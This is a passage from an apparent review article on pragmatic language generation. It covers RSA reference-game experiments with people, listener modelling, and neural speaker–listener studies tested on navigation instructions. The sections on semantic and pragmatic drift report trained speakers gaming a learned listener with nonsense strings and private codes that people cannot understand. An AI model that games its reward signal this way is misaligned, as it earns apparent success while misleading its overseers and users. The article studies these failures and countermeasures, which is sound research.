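In the third experiment, participants read that they had to understand their partner to disarm a bomb. They found this more engaging, but it did not make them more pragmatic. Across the three experiments, Sikos and colleagues found signs of reasoning about the speaker in only two of the 24 conditions, both with colour words. They suggest that people expect a noun, so an adjective makes them wonder why the speaker chose it. Neither model explains this difference between adjectives and nouns.

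The speakers did much better, saying "mitt" for the blue mitt 94% of the time and "green" for the green boot 90% of the time. RSA predicts 67% for both when $\alpha$ is 1, and the observed shares correspond to an $\alpha$ between 3 and 4. The last row of the table shows how much a listener could learn from such consistent choices, but most real listeners did not use that information.

This is convenient for language generation, since the basic RSA speaker already assumes a literal listener. A speaker who expected strangers to reason beyond the literal meaning would say "blue" for the blue boot, and the strangers would often choose the mitt instead.

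Listeners' choices also depend heavily on what stands out in a scene. When the objects were two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, 79% of listeners who heard "blue" chose the mitt, although a speaker who meant it would probably have said "mitt". Among people who heard only an unintelligible word, 69% chose the mitt. RSA also predicted this preference, but only because the prior outweighed its model of the speaker. A listener model that includes word meanings but not visual salience would mispredict listeners' choices in such scenes.

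*Speak before you listen* (2021), a follow-up from the same group, restores some support for RSA. Half of its 120 participants played 18 trials as speaker and then 24 as listener, and the other half played the roles in the opposite order. Those who spoke first chose the pragmatic object more often when they became listeners, but extra practice as a listener alone had no such effect. On the first listening trial, the choices of people who had already been speakers correlated at 0.99 with RSA and 0.85 with the literal listener. For people who began as listeners, the two models did not differ reliably on that trial. Over all trials, RSA fit better in both orders. People can evidently reason about a speaker's alternatives, but many do so only after having to choose words themselves.

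The follow-up also gives a reason to distrust high correlations between RSA's predictions and speakers' choices. The correlation was above 0.97 for every value of $\alpha$ from 0 to 10, including $\alpha = 0$, where the model has no preference for informative words. The shares of speakers who chose the more informative word are better evidence.

### When the speaker and the listener know different things

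Testing whether speakers model their listeners requires a situation in which the two have different information. Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2020) define audience design as modelling what listeners know and tailoring utterances to that model. People clearly do this in some settings. In a 1987 experiment by Isaacs and Clark, described in Wu and Cai's *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), people talked about postcards of New York. They used just place names once they believed that their partner was a New Yorker, and fuller descriptions otherwise.

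Researchers disagree about how much of this modelling happens while people plan a sentence. In an experiment by Horton and Keysar, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground*, speakers described an object such as a large triangle while also seeing a smaller triangle that was sometimes hidden from the listener. "The big triangle" makes sense if the listener can see both triangles, but "the triangle" is enough if the small one is hidden. With unlimited time, speakers said "big" only when the listener could see the small triangle. Under time pressure, they did not take the listener's view into account.

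Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, concluded that speakers plan an utterance without regard to the listener, then check the plan for conflicts with what they and the listener both know. Vanlangendonck (2013) points out that, if so, speakers should treat shared and private information alike early in planning, and should need extra time to make corrections.

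This process resembles a pragmatic speaker in which a base speaker proposes utterances and a listener model checks them, except that time pressure cuts the check short. However, the check may be much simpler than predicting what the listener will do. To drop the word "big", a speaker only has to notice that the small triangle is hidden from the listener. Saying "big" is also usually harmless, since a listener who sees one triangle will probably pick it anyway. The experiment therefore does not show that hurried speakers would ignore a listener who was about to misunderstand them.

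Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, treat partial perspective-taking as a sensible way to save effort. Considering another person's view takes effort, but two people who want to understand each other can share the work. How much a speaker should do therefore depends on how much the listener is likely to do. In one experiment, barriers hid part of a display from the speaker but not from the listener. Speakers gave more detailed descriptions, as if to allow for objects they could not see. The researchers also found that the scripted speakers in earlier studies gave less information than real speakers do, which may have made the listeners in those studies look more self-centred than they were.

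If speakers ignore the listener's view to save effort, they should consider it when they have a good reason to. The results with hidden objects fit this prediction, but a 2012 experiment by Wardlow Lane and Liersch, also described on the University of Edinburgh page, seems not to. Speakers who could earn points or cash by keeping the hidden object secret became more likely to reveal it by saying "big". However, the experiment rewarded them for concealment rather than for being understood, and trying to hide an object may keep speakers thinking about it.

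*A Mechanistic Framework for Explaining Audience Design in Language Production* (Ferreira, 2019) distinguishes two ways that speech can come to suit a listener. The first requires less effort: facts the speaker already knows, such as that the listener is a child, shape the sentence from the start. In the second, the speaker predicts the effect of a planned utterance and can revise it before speaking. Only the second resembles ranking with a listener model. The Edinburgh page describes an even less demanding possibility, in which a speaker treats information as shared because they associate it strongly enough with a person in memory. Speech that suits the listener is therefore weak evidence that the speaker simulated the listener.

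### Redundant words and visual search

People often say "the blue mug" when there is only one mug in sight. In basic RSA, "the mug" and "the blue mug" both lead the literal listener to the target with probability 1, so the extra word lowers the utterance's score without helping the listener. Goodman and Frank suggest that redundancy can be a precaution. A speaker who is unsure whether the listener will draw the intended inference can reasonably say "glasses and no hat" instead of "glasses". The listeners who chose the wrong boot or mitt half the time show that this precaution is worthwhile. But it does not explain "the blue mug", because when there is only one mug, the listener does not need to draw an inference to identify it.

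Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2022), in *The social basis of referential communication*, explain redundant colour words by the work that listeners do to find an object. Suppose a table holds 20 objects, three of them blue, including the only mug, and a listener checks them one at a time in random order. With "the mug", the listener checks 10.5 objects on average to find it. With "the blue mug", the listener finds the same object, but if "blue" limits the search to blue objects, the average falls to two.

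Their model selects descriptions that minimise this expected search as the listener processes each word in turn, so word order matters. An English listener hears "blue" before "mug" and can start looking at blue things straight away, while a Spanish listener hears the colour after the noun, when it is less useful. This fits the observation that English speakers use more redundant colour words than Spanish speakers do. The model also predicted people's ratings of descriptions better than an alternative based on brevity.

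For a language generator, this means the probability of a correct choice is an incomplete measure of understanding. A listener model that predicts only which object people pick will score "the mug" and "the blue mug" equally, even if people find the mug much faster with the second. To rank the easier description higher, the model would also have to predict search time or effort.

### Differences among listeners

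Listeners vary in how much they read into a speaker's choice of words. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, found that logical reasoning ability and theory of mind predict pragmatic reasoning in reference games, while working memory capacity does not. Goodman and Frank cite a study in which about 15% of participants showed some sign of reasoning through more layers than the basic model contains. Mayn also asked participants to explain their choices and found that visual features of some earlier test materials had let people choose correctly without any pragmatic reasoning.

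A person may also interpret the same message differently depending on who sent it. In *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025) told participants that a simple program picked at random among the true messages available. Suppose the message "green" fits both a green square and a green triangle, and there is a message for "triangle" but none for "square". The program always sends "green" for the square but only half the time for the triangle, so when it sends "green", the square is twice as likely as the triangle, with a probability of 2/3.

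Of the 79 people in the analysis, only one consistently gave answers near 2/3 in the first half of the experiment. Most gave the two objects equal chances. Some participants then practised listing every message that fitted each object. They did this almost perfectly, but their estimates did not improve. By contrast, Mayn and colleagues report that most people favour the square when they believe the sender is another adult, although participants in the one-word experiments with boots and mitts showed such a preference only for colour words. In *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025), participants were more likely to take an ambiguous message literally if they thought it came from a child.

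Wu and Cai (September 2026) collect many other examples. British listeners who hear "bonnet" think more often of an engine cover if the accent is British, and of a hat if it is American. "The tall cup" normally makes people expect a short cup nearby, but not if the speaker has been mislabelling objects and adding needless adjectives. People also adapt to machines when they speak. They reuse a computer's words more if its start-up screen presents it as a basic system, and they talk more slowly to a voice assistant than to a person.

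Listeners pay less attention to the exact words of someone with a weak command of the language, while speakers choose their words more carefully when addressing such a person. Wu and Cai argue that these seemingly contradictory findings both follow from one model of the conversation partner, which has three parameters: identity (which messages and forms to expect from the partner), fidelity (how reliably words and meanings correspond for the partner) and knowledge (how much the partner knows).

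A learner's low fidelity can make listeners rely less on the literal words and make speakers put in more effort, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose someone says "the mother gave the candle the daughter", and is 100 times as likely to mean that the daughter received the candle as the reverse. If a fluent speaker drops the word "to" 0.5% of the time, the odds of the sensible meaning are 100 × 0.005, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. If a learner drops it 3% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 75%, so the listener should rely less on the literal words. Now suppose that a longer instruction raises a fluent listener's chance of understanding from 95% to 98%, but a learner's from 60% to 85%, so the extra effort is worth much more with the learner.

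Wu and Cai draw their evidence from existing experiments, most of which tested listening or speaking separately. They conjecture that linguistic competence divides into fidelity and knowledge, and predict that second-language speakers, children and machines will differ in the two.

There is therefore no single human listener for a program to model. A model that accurately predicts how a listener interprets another person may be wrong when the words come from a machine, because the listener may not assume that the machine had a reason for choosing them. The right prediction can also change during a conversation. Mayn found that people quickly revise their view of how competent a particular speaker is. After a program gives a few careless descriptions, it may need to spell out what its listener would earlier have inferred.

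## Experiments with artificial listeners

When both the speaker and the listener are programs, researchers can run thousands of games, control what each side has learned, and train a second listener to check the speaker's success with the first. They can then find out why a listener model fails, which is hard to do with people. The main experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2024 and used small neural networks. Later work has applied several of their ideas to large pretrained models.

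### Training a speaker to skip the search

A speaker that samples and ranks must consult its listener model about every candidate each time it speaks. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained a speaker that does this work in advance. Their amortised speaker sees the target and the distractors and produces a single description, without comparing alternatives. During training, a fixed listener model $L_0$ interprets each description $u$ of the target $t$, and the training algorithm adjusts the speaker to reduce the loss

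$$-\log P_{L_0}(t \mid u) + C(u)$$

This is the RSA speaker's utility with its sign reversed, so the speaker learns to produce the descriptions that an RSA speaker would prefer.

Each game used three images. In ShapeWorld, an artificial data set, each image shows one coloured shape, and 15 words are enough to describe them all. In Colors, the images are patches of colour, and people's descriptions of them contain about 1,400 different words. White and colleagues split the training data into thirds so that they could tell whether the speaker had merely learned the quirks of one network. They used one third to train the speaker and its listener model, another to train a validation listener for deciding when to stop training, and the last to train evaluation listeners for measuring the final result.

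In Colors, the amortised speaker succeeded 94% of the time with an evaluation listener, compared with 67% for a captioning network that saw only the target, and was about as fast. In ShapeWorld, the amortised speaker also handled colours and shapes left out of its training, and came closest to an RSA speaker that checks every possible utterance. A similar network trained to imitate descriptions did poorly on the omitted colours and shapes, probably because it had memorised particular contexts.

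The training algorithm for the amortised speaker had access to the listener model's internals, so it could calculate how changing each word would affect the listener's probabilities. White and colleagues also trained a speaker whose only feedback was whether the listener had picked the right image. This speaker did no better than the captioning network in ShapeWorld and failed to learn Colors at all.

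The amortised speaker succeeded, but its wording was odd. A language model trained on people's descriptions of colours gave the amortised speaker's descriptions a lower probability than those from a speaker that samples and ranks. Yet the evaluation listener interpreted the amortised speaker's descriptions more accurately than people's. White and colleagues could not tell whether the wording was unusual but clear, or whether it would confuse people.

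### Nonsense that convinces one listener

Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, showed that the success in ShapeWorld depended on the tiny vocabulary. They trained speakers and listeners on 15,000 random games, each with one target and two distractors. One speaker could use only the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur in ShapeWorld captions. The other could use all 51,000 tokens in the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2. The researchers tested both speakers with the listener that had trained them and with a held-out listener:

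| Vocabulary | Training listener, training games | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, new games | Speaker's tokens that occur in ShapeWorld captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 36% | 1% |

A listener that guesses is right 33% of the time. The speaker with the large vocabulary had therefore learned to communicate about new images, but only with one particular network. Almost none of its tokens related to shapes or colours. Training the speaker to do well with a listener model had shifted its words away from their ordinary meaning, an effect called semantic drift. Even with the small vocabulary, switching to a held-out listener lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

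Wang and colleagues attributed the drift to the listener's overconfidence. The listener had to divide its probability among three images and could not reject a description. It had learned from captions such as "blue circle", so its response to a token from outside that domain was largely arbitrary but could still be confident. The speaker could choose from about $10^{47}$ strings of up to ten tokens, and training led it to strings that happened to make the listener confident in the right image. The distribution shift was severe because only the reward limited how far the speaker could move from the listener's training data.

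To test this explanation, the researchers measured the listener's uncertainty by its entropy, which is 0 when the listener is certain and $\log 3$ (about 1.10) when it assigns all three images equal probability. An ideal listener would be certain about a correct caption and completely uncertain about a meaningless one. The single listener was almost as certain about meaningless strings as about correct captions. However, these strings came from a speaker that had learned to convince a single listener, so such a listener might be less confident about random nonsense than this test suggests.

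### Why an ensemble helped and dropout did not

The remedy was to train the speaker with several listeners at once. In an ensemble, $n$ separately trained listeners each assign a probability to the target, and the speaker's reward depends on the average:

$$P(t \mid u)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}P_j(t \mid u)$$

If one of 30 listeners assigns the target a probability of 99% after a string of nonsense, and the other 29 assign it 33% on average, the ensemble's average is only about 35%. If all 30 assign the target 95% after "red circle", the speaker gains far more from the ordinary phrase.

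Wang and colleagues compared the ensemble with dropout, which takes less compute because it needs only one network. Their dropout listener disabled a random 10% of the network's units on each pass and averaged the predictions over many passes. The ensemble was much less certain about the meaningless strings, while the dropout listener was as overconfident as the single listener. Raising the dropout rate to 20% or 30% made no difference.

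The ensemble members had different random starting values and different training data. Their predictions agreed on ordinary captions, where each member was at least 92% accurate, but differed on unfamiliar strings, which makes the average less confident on those strings. Passes through a single network with dropout share weights, so they probably share most of their accidental associations.

As the ensemble grew from one listener to 30, the speaker's success with held-out listeners approached its success with the ensemble. More passes through the dropout listener did not have this effect. Even with 30 listeners, only 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the ShapeWorld vocabulary, with a standard error of 12 points across ten training runs. The speaker also tended to repeat words. This measure counts only whether each token is in the ShapeWorld vocabulary, so "red green shape" would score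 100% as a description of a red circle.

Wang and colleagues also represented words as points in a space where words with related meanings lie close together, and computed the distance between the speakers' descriptions and correct captions. Over whole descriptions, the average distance was 10.4 for the speaker trained with the ensemble and 13.0 for the one trained with a single listener, but for the first word alone the distances were nearly the same, at 8.5 and 8.7. Zhao and colleagues later used ensembles to rank walking directions and tested the results with people.

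### Reranking compared with fine-tuning

Besides using an ensemble of listeners, a designer can limit how far the speaker drifts. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared several ways of letting a listener's reward influence a captioning network. Their games used cartoon scenes of two characters, Mike and Jenny. The listener chose between a target and one distractor, so random guessing succeeds half the time.

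Fine-tuning uses the reward to update the captioning network. Reranking keeps that network frozen, draws 20 captions from it and trains only the part that chooses among them. One reranker learned to score captions directly. The other learned to predict which picture the listener would pick and multiplied this prediction by the caption's probability, which makes it a pragmatic speaker with a learned listener model.

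The researchers trained these speakers with a joint listener, which learned at the same time as the speaker. They then tested them with a fixed listener, which had learned from human captions and had played no part in the speakers' training, and with people. The table gives success rates for difficult pairs of pictures:

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only, no captions | 98% | – | 50% |
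| Captioning only | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the captioning network | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Captioning and game learned together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Reranking by a direct score | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Reranking with a learned listener model | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The speaker that did best with the listener it was trained with was of no use to human listeners. People did worse with a fine-tuned speaker than with a captioning model that had not been trained on the game, but they did eight percentage points better than with that captioning model when a learned listener model reranked the captions. The reranker cannot invent a code because it can only choose among captions from a frozen network. Lazaridou and colleagues expected reranking to work badly with a general language model whose sentences do not fit the situation.

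They distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the speaker's grammar breaks down, as when one fine-tuned speaker kept repeating the word "camping". In semantic drift, a word stops fitting the picture, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. This definition is narrower than the one Wang and colleagues use. In pragmatic drift, the sentence may be grammatical and true, but the speaker and its listener give it a meaning that people would not.

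The researchers isolated pragmatic drift by restricting the speaker to captions people had written for the target, so its output was always fluent and accurate. When only the reranker could adapt, the speaker succeeded 88% of the time with the joint listener and 92% with people. When the visual parts of both networks could also adapt, success rose to 96% with the joint listener but fell to 88% with people. In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the joint listener picked the right picture. The sentence had evidently acquired an additional meaning for the two programs. This could have been anything from the colour of the hat to the brightness of the picture, and checking the speaker's sentences for grammar and truth would not have revealed it.

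### Learning the listener model from a partner's choices

Researchers can also train a listener model directly on what a partner picks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, did this in a simulation of a child learning to talk. The speaker, in the role of the child, could use 200 words. Its partner, in the role of a fluent adult, had already learned to match captions to photographs. The partner's behaviour depended on the probability it gave to the photograph it considered most likely:

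- Below a lower threshold, it abstained, and the speaker received a small penalty.
- Between the lower and an upper threshold, it picked the photograph and showed the speaker a human-written caption of the target to learn from.
- Above the upper threshold, it picked the photograph and gave no caption.

A correct pick earned the speaker a reward of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of 1.

The speaker's listener model started out untrained and learned to predict the partner's picks while the speaker was learning to describe. For each target $t$, the speaker drew a set of candidates and chose the one with the highest score

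$$P_{S_0}(u \mid t)\cdot P_{L}(t \mid u)^{w}$$

where $S_0$ is the base speaker and $L$ the listener model. With a weight $w$ of 1, both count equally, as in Andreas and Klein's score with $\lambda = 0.5$. With a weight of 1,000, the listener model effectively decides alone. The researchers raised the weight gradually from zero, because the predictions of an untrained listener model would only have added noise. When the partner abstained, there was no choice to learn from, so the listener model skipped those games. It therefore had no direct way to learn which descriptions would leave the partner too unsure to answer.

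Liu and colleagues trained some speakers with random distractors and others with distractors similar to the target. The partner's accuracy was as follows:

| Speaker | Random distractors | Similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No listener model | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Listener model with weight 0 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Listener model with weight 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Listener model with weight 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
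| Copy of the partner as listener model, high weight | 0.89 | 0.87 |

With human captions, the partner reached 0.92. Only part of the gain from 0.81 to 0.88 comes from ranking with a listener model, because some of it appears even when the listener model has zero weight in the choice. Compared with these zero-weight controls, a highly weighted listener model added three percentage points with random distractors and five with similar ones. The learned model was about as useful as an exact copy of the partner, so its prediction errors reduced the speaker's success very little.

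The paper's text does not entirely match its table. Liu and colleagues write that speakers with the combined score (weight 1) generally failed to outperform those that ignored their listener model, but in the table they score two or three points higher. They also say that a high weight brings larger relative gains with random distractors than with similar ones, but their figures are 3.0% for random and 4.6% for similar distractors. For random distractors, they report a 15.6% gain in fluency, while the table implies about 20%. The table gives no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of two or three points may not be reliable. Liu and colleagues report no results with a held-out listener or with people.

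Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, moved the simulated child and adult from pictures to text. Their speaker summarises a passage, and a frozen listener answers a question about the passage from the summary alone. The speaker's reward depends on how closely the answer matches the correct one. Without a length penalty, the summaries grew from about 50% to more than 70% of the passage's length. Under a strong length penalty, the speaker wrote in a telegraphic style, dropping words such as "the" and "of".

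Leaving out such words made sense with this listener, because its answers had got only slightly worse when the researchers removed them from the original passages. Penalizing text to which the listener assigned low probability mostly prevented the telegraphic style. But none of the speakers improved in grammar, and those that Stöpler and colleagues trained from scratch soon produced nonsense. A frozen listener cannot develop a private code with the speaker, but the speaker can still exploit the listener's fixed quirks.

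### Adapting to a new partner

A listener model that fits one partner may be wrong for the next. Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, built one that adjusts to a stranger within a few games. They created 120 artificial listeners, each of which knew 5,000 words spread unevenly over ten languages. One might know mostly Greek and a little French, for example, and another mostly Japanese. The speaker had to work out from its partner's choices which language to use. In each session of 20 games with the same partner, it repeated these steps:

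1. Generate five descriptions of the target in each language, which makes 50 candidates.
2. Start from a general listener model and adjust it in five small steps so that it better predicts what this partner has picked so far.
3. Use the adjusted model to predict how likely the partner is to pick the target after each candidate, and output the best one.
4. Add the partner's response to the record.

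The model needs so few steps because it was trained by meta-learning, which makes a model easy to adjust. During training, the algorithm repeatedly drew one of 80 training listeners, adjusted the model to part of that listener's record and measured how well the adjusted model predicted another of the listener's choices. It then changed the model's starting values to reduce the error that remained after adjustment.

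The target appeared among nine similar photographs, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. With 20 test listeners that had played no part in training, the results were:

| How the speaker chose among its candidates | Success |
|---|---|
| Base speaker's probability | 37.4% |
| Ordinary listener model | 42.8% |
| Ordinary listener model with fine-tuning | 44.3% |
| Listener model that adapts to the partner | 58.2% |
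| The test listener itself | 91.2% |

Fine-tuning an ordinary listener model helped little, so most of the gain came from training the model in advance to adapt. The last row shows that in at least 91% of games, the candidate set contained a description that worked. About four fifths of the adaptive speaker's remaining loss (33 of 42 percentage points) therefore came from ranking.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that accurate predictions of a partner's responses lead to good choices. Their theorem compares a speaker that picks candidates in proportion to their predicted success with one that does so in proportion to their true success. The KL divergence between the two is at most

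$$\frac{1}{\delta}\left(N\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\sigma)}}+W_0(\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the average prediction error, $N$ is the number of candidates, $\delta$ is a lower limit on the sum of their predicted success rates, and $\sigma$ is the share of training descriptions that the speaker chose with its model rather than at random. $W_0(\varepsilon)$ is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. With 50 candidates whose predicted success rates average 50% and $\sigma$ at 0.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.2, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 gives 0.02. The theorem does not cover a speaker that always takes the top-ranked candidate, as the speaker in the tests did.

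In a second task, the speaker guided listeners through simulated household chores, with instructions that ranged from a whole task ("cool the wine bottle") to single actions. More detailed instructions carried a larger penalty. When the penalty for detail was low or moderate, the adaptive speaker got more chores done with less instruction than a speaker that chose the level of detail at random. When it was very high, the adaptive speaker mostly gave whole-task instructions and did no better than the random one. Random choice is a weak baseline, and whether a listener knows Greek is a much cruder difference than most differences between people. The experiments show that a listener model can learn about a partner from a handful of responses, but not that it can pick up subtle differences between partners.

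In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker to adapt without giving it a listener model to consult. They had two copies of a 12-billion-parameter multimodal model play repeated reference games, and sampled four descriptions for each target. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had led the simulated listener to choose the target. In later games with people, the speaker's messages about photographs became up to 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%.

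Both parts of the training signal were necessary. A speaker trained on success alone made its messages 7% longer over the game, and one trained on brevity alone produced short messages that were hard to understand. Like the amortised speaker, this speaker used the simulated listener during training. Vaduguru and colleagues present their study as an extension of the programme Lazaridou and colleagues proposed in 2020.

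### Partners who reason to different depths

Partners can also differ in how far they reason about each other. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* tests this with coloured shapes and messages of one or two words. One speaker expected a literal listener, and the other expected a pragmatic listener and so left more unsaid. With four distractors, their messages averaged 1.24 and 1.09 words. The listeners had learned the words imperfectly from examples. Their accuracy was as follows:

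| | Speaker expects a literal listener | Speaker expects a pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic listener | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Explicit wording raised scores by four to five percentage points for both literal and pragmatic listeners. When the speaker was terse, a pragmatic listener scored only 0.7 points higher than a literal one. An extra word helps even a listener capable of the inference, because the listener may have misunderstood another word. Learners also did better with an explicit speaker than with a terse one. Pragmatic learners reached 84.8% with the explicit speaker and 83.2% with the terse one, and literal learners reached 80.7% and 79.1%. These results favour modelling a literal listener when a language generator's actual listener is unknown, as do the experiments in which most people did not reason much beyond the literal meaning.

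A mismatch in depth can reduce coordination far more when agents cannot exchange words. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents built on large language models repeatedly chose between two options, A and B, and scored only if their choices differed. An agent of depth 0 ignores its partner, one of depth 1 assumes a partner of depth 0, and one of depth 2 assumes a partner of depth 1. If two agents of depth 1 each expect the other to choose A, both choose B and score nothing. Pairs whose depths differed by one earned the maximum of 75 points, while all other pairs averaged between 0 and 22.

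Mu and colleagues then built an agent that simulates partners of all three depths, counts how often each simulation mispredicts the real partner, and relies on the most accurate one. Zhu and colleagues used the same strategy of learning from a partner's record, but here the agent has only three possibilities to distinguish.

### Why a held-out listener is the minimum check

Success with the listener that trained a speaker shows only that the speaker has found signals to which that one network responds correctly. Testing the speaker with a held-out listener, which requires only setting aside some data and training another network, shows whether the signals depend on the peculiarities of a single network. If a second listener trained on the same kind of captions does no better than chance, people who know the language will probably have to guess too.

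Passing the check is weaker evidence, because separately trained listeners can share a weakness. The listeners of White and colleagues, for example, recognised colours more accurately than shapes, so their speakers mentioned colours more often. All the evaluation listeners had the same design, so tests with them could not show whether this preference would suit a different kind of listener.

A held-out listener also loses its value as a check once someone trains a speaker with it. The fixed listener of Lazaridou and colleagues predicted people's success well while they used it only for testing. The researchers then retrained their best speakers with it. People understood two of the retrained speakers about equally well, with 86% success for the reranker with a direct score and 87% for the one with a learned listener model. The fixed listener's success rates for the same two speakers were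 93% and 88%.

The fixed listener could also undervalue good descriptions. It did slightly better with the captioning network's own sentences than with human captions, although people did better with the human ones. When a speaker picked human captions at random, the fixed listener succeeded 72% of the time and people 81%. With the network's sentences, the listener succeeded 73% of the time and people 78%.

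Even a held-out listener of a different design can rank speakers wrongly. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained eight speakers with simulated listeners, then tested them with people and with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from a different family. They scored each speaker by how far it fell short of human-written descriptions on accuracy and brevity combined. The speaker that ranked first with Qwen ranked fifth with people, and the one that ranked first with people ranked fourth with Qwen. People found the target 73.9% of the time with the speaker that ranked second with Qwen, slightly less often than before the speaker was trained (75.2%).

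## Tests in which people follow generated instructions

A person following generated directions through a building can go wrong at every turn, recover by luck or stop one room short, whereas a person picking one of three pictures can make only two mistakes. Researchers can record the path the person takes and compare it with the route the instruction was meant to describe. These tests therefore show whether people can carry out the instruction that a listener model ranks first.

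### Hallways, beakers and shapes

*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) extended ranking with a listener model from single descriptions to sequences of instructions. It used four small simulated worlds. In one, the follower walks through hallways with patterned floors and a few objects. In the other three, the follower mixes and drains beakers of coloured liquid, moves coloured figures, or adds and removes geometric shapes.

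The speaker wrote one sentence at a time. For each sentence, the base speaker generated 20 candidates by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at every step instead of sampling. The speaker ranked the candidates by Andreas and Klein's weighted score, using a listener model to estimate how likely a follower was to take the intended actions. The base speaker and the listener model were each an ensemble of ten networks.

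The researchers took 50 action sequences from each world and had three online workers try to carry out the instructions for each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in the intended state:

| Source of the instructions | Hallways | Beakers | Figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base speaker | 62.8 | 29.3 | 31.3 | 60.0 |
| Pragmatic speaker | 75.2 | 75.3 | 69.3 | 88.0 |
| People | 73.2 | 83.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 |

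If the 150 attempts behind each figure were independent, the 12-point gain in the hallways would have a standard error of about five points. The other gains, of 28 to 46 points, are far too large to be chance. The pragmatic speaker's extra networks do not explain its advantage. It had 20 networks and the base speaker had ten, but when Fried and colleagues gave each speaker ten networks in total, the gains were still 12 to 44 points.

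This did not require a very accurate listener model. When it followed human-written instructions, it reached the right final state only about 70% of the time in the worlds with beakers, figures and shapes. With shapes, the pragmatic speaker's instructions even did better than human-written ones. In one example, both the base speaker and a human writer asked for a shape to be brought back but left out where to put it, while the pragmatic speaker named the place.

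Fried and colleagues also scored the instructions with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with human-written references. BLEU fell by about one point in the hallways and with the beakers, although people's success rose by 12 points in the hallways and 46 with the beakers. They had used BLEU to choose the relative weights of the base speaker and the listener model, so better weights may exist.

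### Whether automatic scores predict where people go

Most later tests use Room-to-Room, a collection of routes through real houses, each with directions written by people. A simulator built from panoramic photographs lets a person or a program walk the routes. By 2021, researchers routinely added machine-written directions to the training data for programs that follow directions, but nobody had checked whether people could follow those machine-written directions.

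Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, collected 11,886 attempts by 37 people, with three people for each set of directions. They tested two widely used neural generators, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, a program that fills in templates, and human-written directions, some of which they had deliberately corrupted. An attempt succeeded if the person reached the goal. Afterwards, people rated the directions from 1 (far too many mistakes to follow) to 5 (no mistakes). On 340 routes, the results were:

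| Directions | Success | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower | 42.3% | 3.64 |
| Templates | 43.6% | 3.48 |
| EnvDrop | 47.7% | 3.83 |
| Human, with objects and rooms swapped | 51.3% | 3.33 |
| Human, with directions such as "left" swapped | 58.9% | 3.67 |
| Human, with steps dropped, repeated or reordered | 62.6% | 3.85 |
| Human, unaltered | 75.1% | 4.25 |

People found their way more often with deliberately corrupted human directions than with either generator's directions, but their ratings did not reflect this. They rated EnvDrop's directions higher than human directions with "left" and "right" mixed up, yet reached the goal 11 percentage points less often with EnvDrop's.

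The researchers then tested which automatic scores predict people's success, using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that a score orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. For individual machine-written directions, BLEU and three similar measures of word overlap (ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr) had a $\tau$ of about zero. Programs trained to follow directions, which are listener models for this task, gave a better score. Directions were scored by how close a program came to the intended route when it tried to follow them. With one program, $\tau$ was between 0.17 and 0.23, and with the average of three it was between 0.21 and 0.27. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.24 means that the score orders 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

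A speaker that ranks with such a listener model will therefore often choose the worse of two candidates. The programs were also unreliable at ranking the sources of directions. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues think this is because the templates and the corrupted directions differ in style from anything the programs had learned from.

They also trained a scorer that rates how well directions match a route without simulating a walk. Its training data contained matching pairs and pairs in which they had corrupted the directions or the route, so it included some of the mistakes that generators make. The scorer predicted success about as well as the three programs did and predicted people's ratings better.

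### Directions ranked by simulated walks

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues used the same simulated houses to find out whether search failures or ranking failures were larger. They tested three small speakers. One was GPT-2 fine-tuned on directions, and the other two, an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence step by step) and a Transformer, were trained from scratch. People followed each system's directions on 75 routes. The researchers recruited 213 followers online and approved only those who reached the goal in a test with easy human-written directions.

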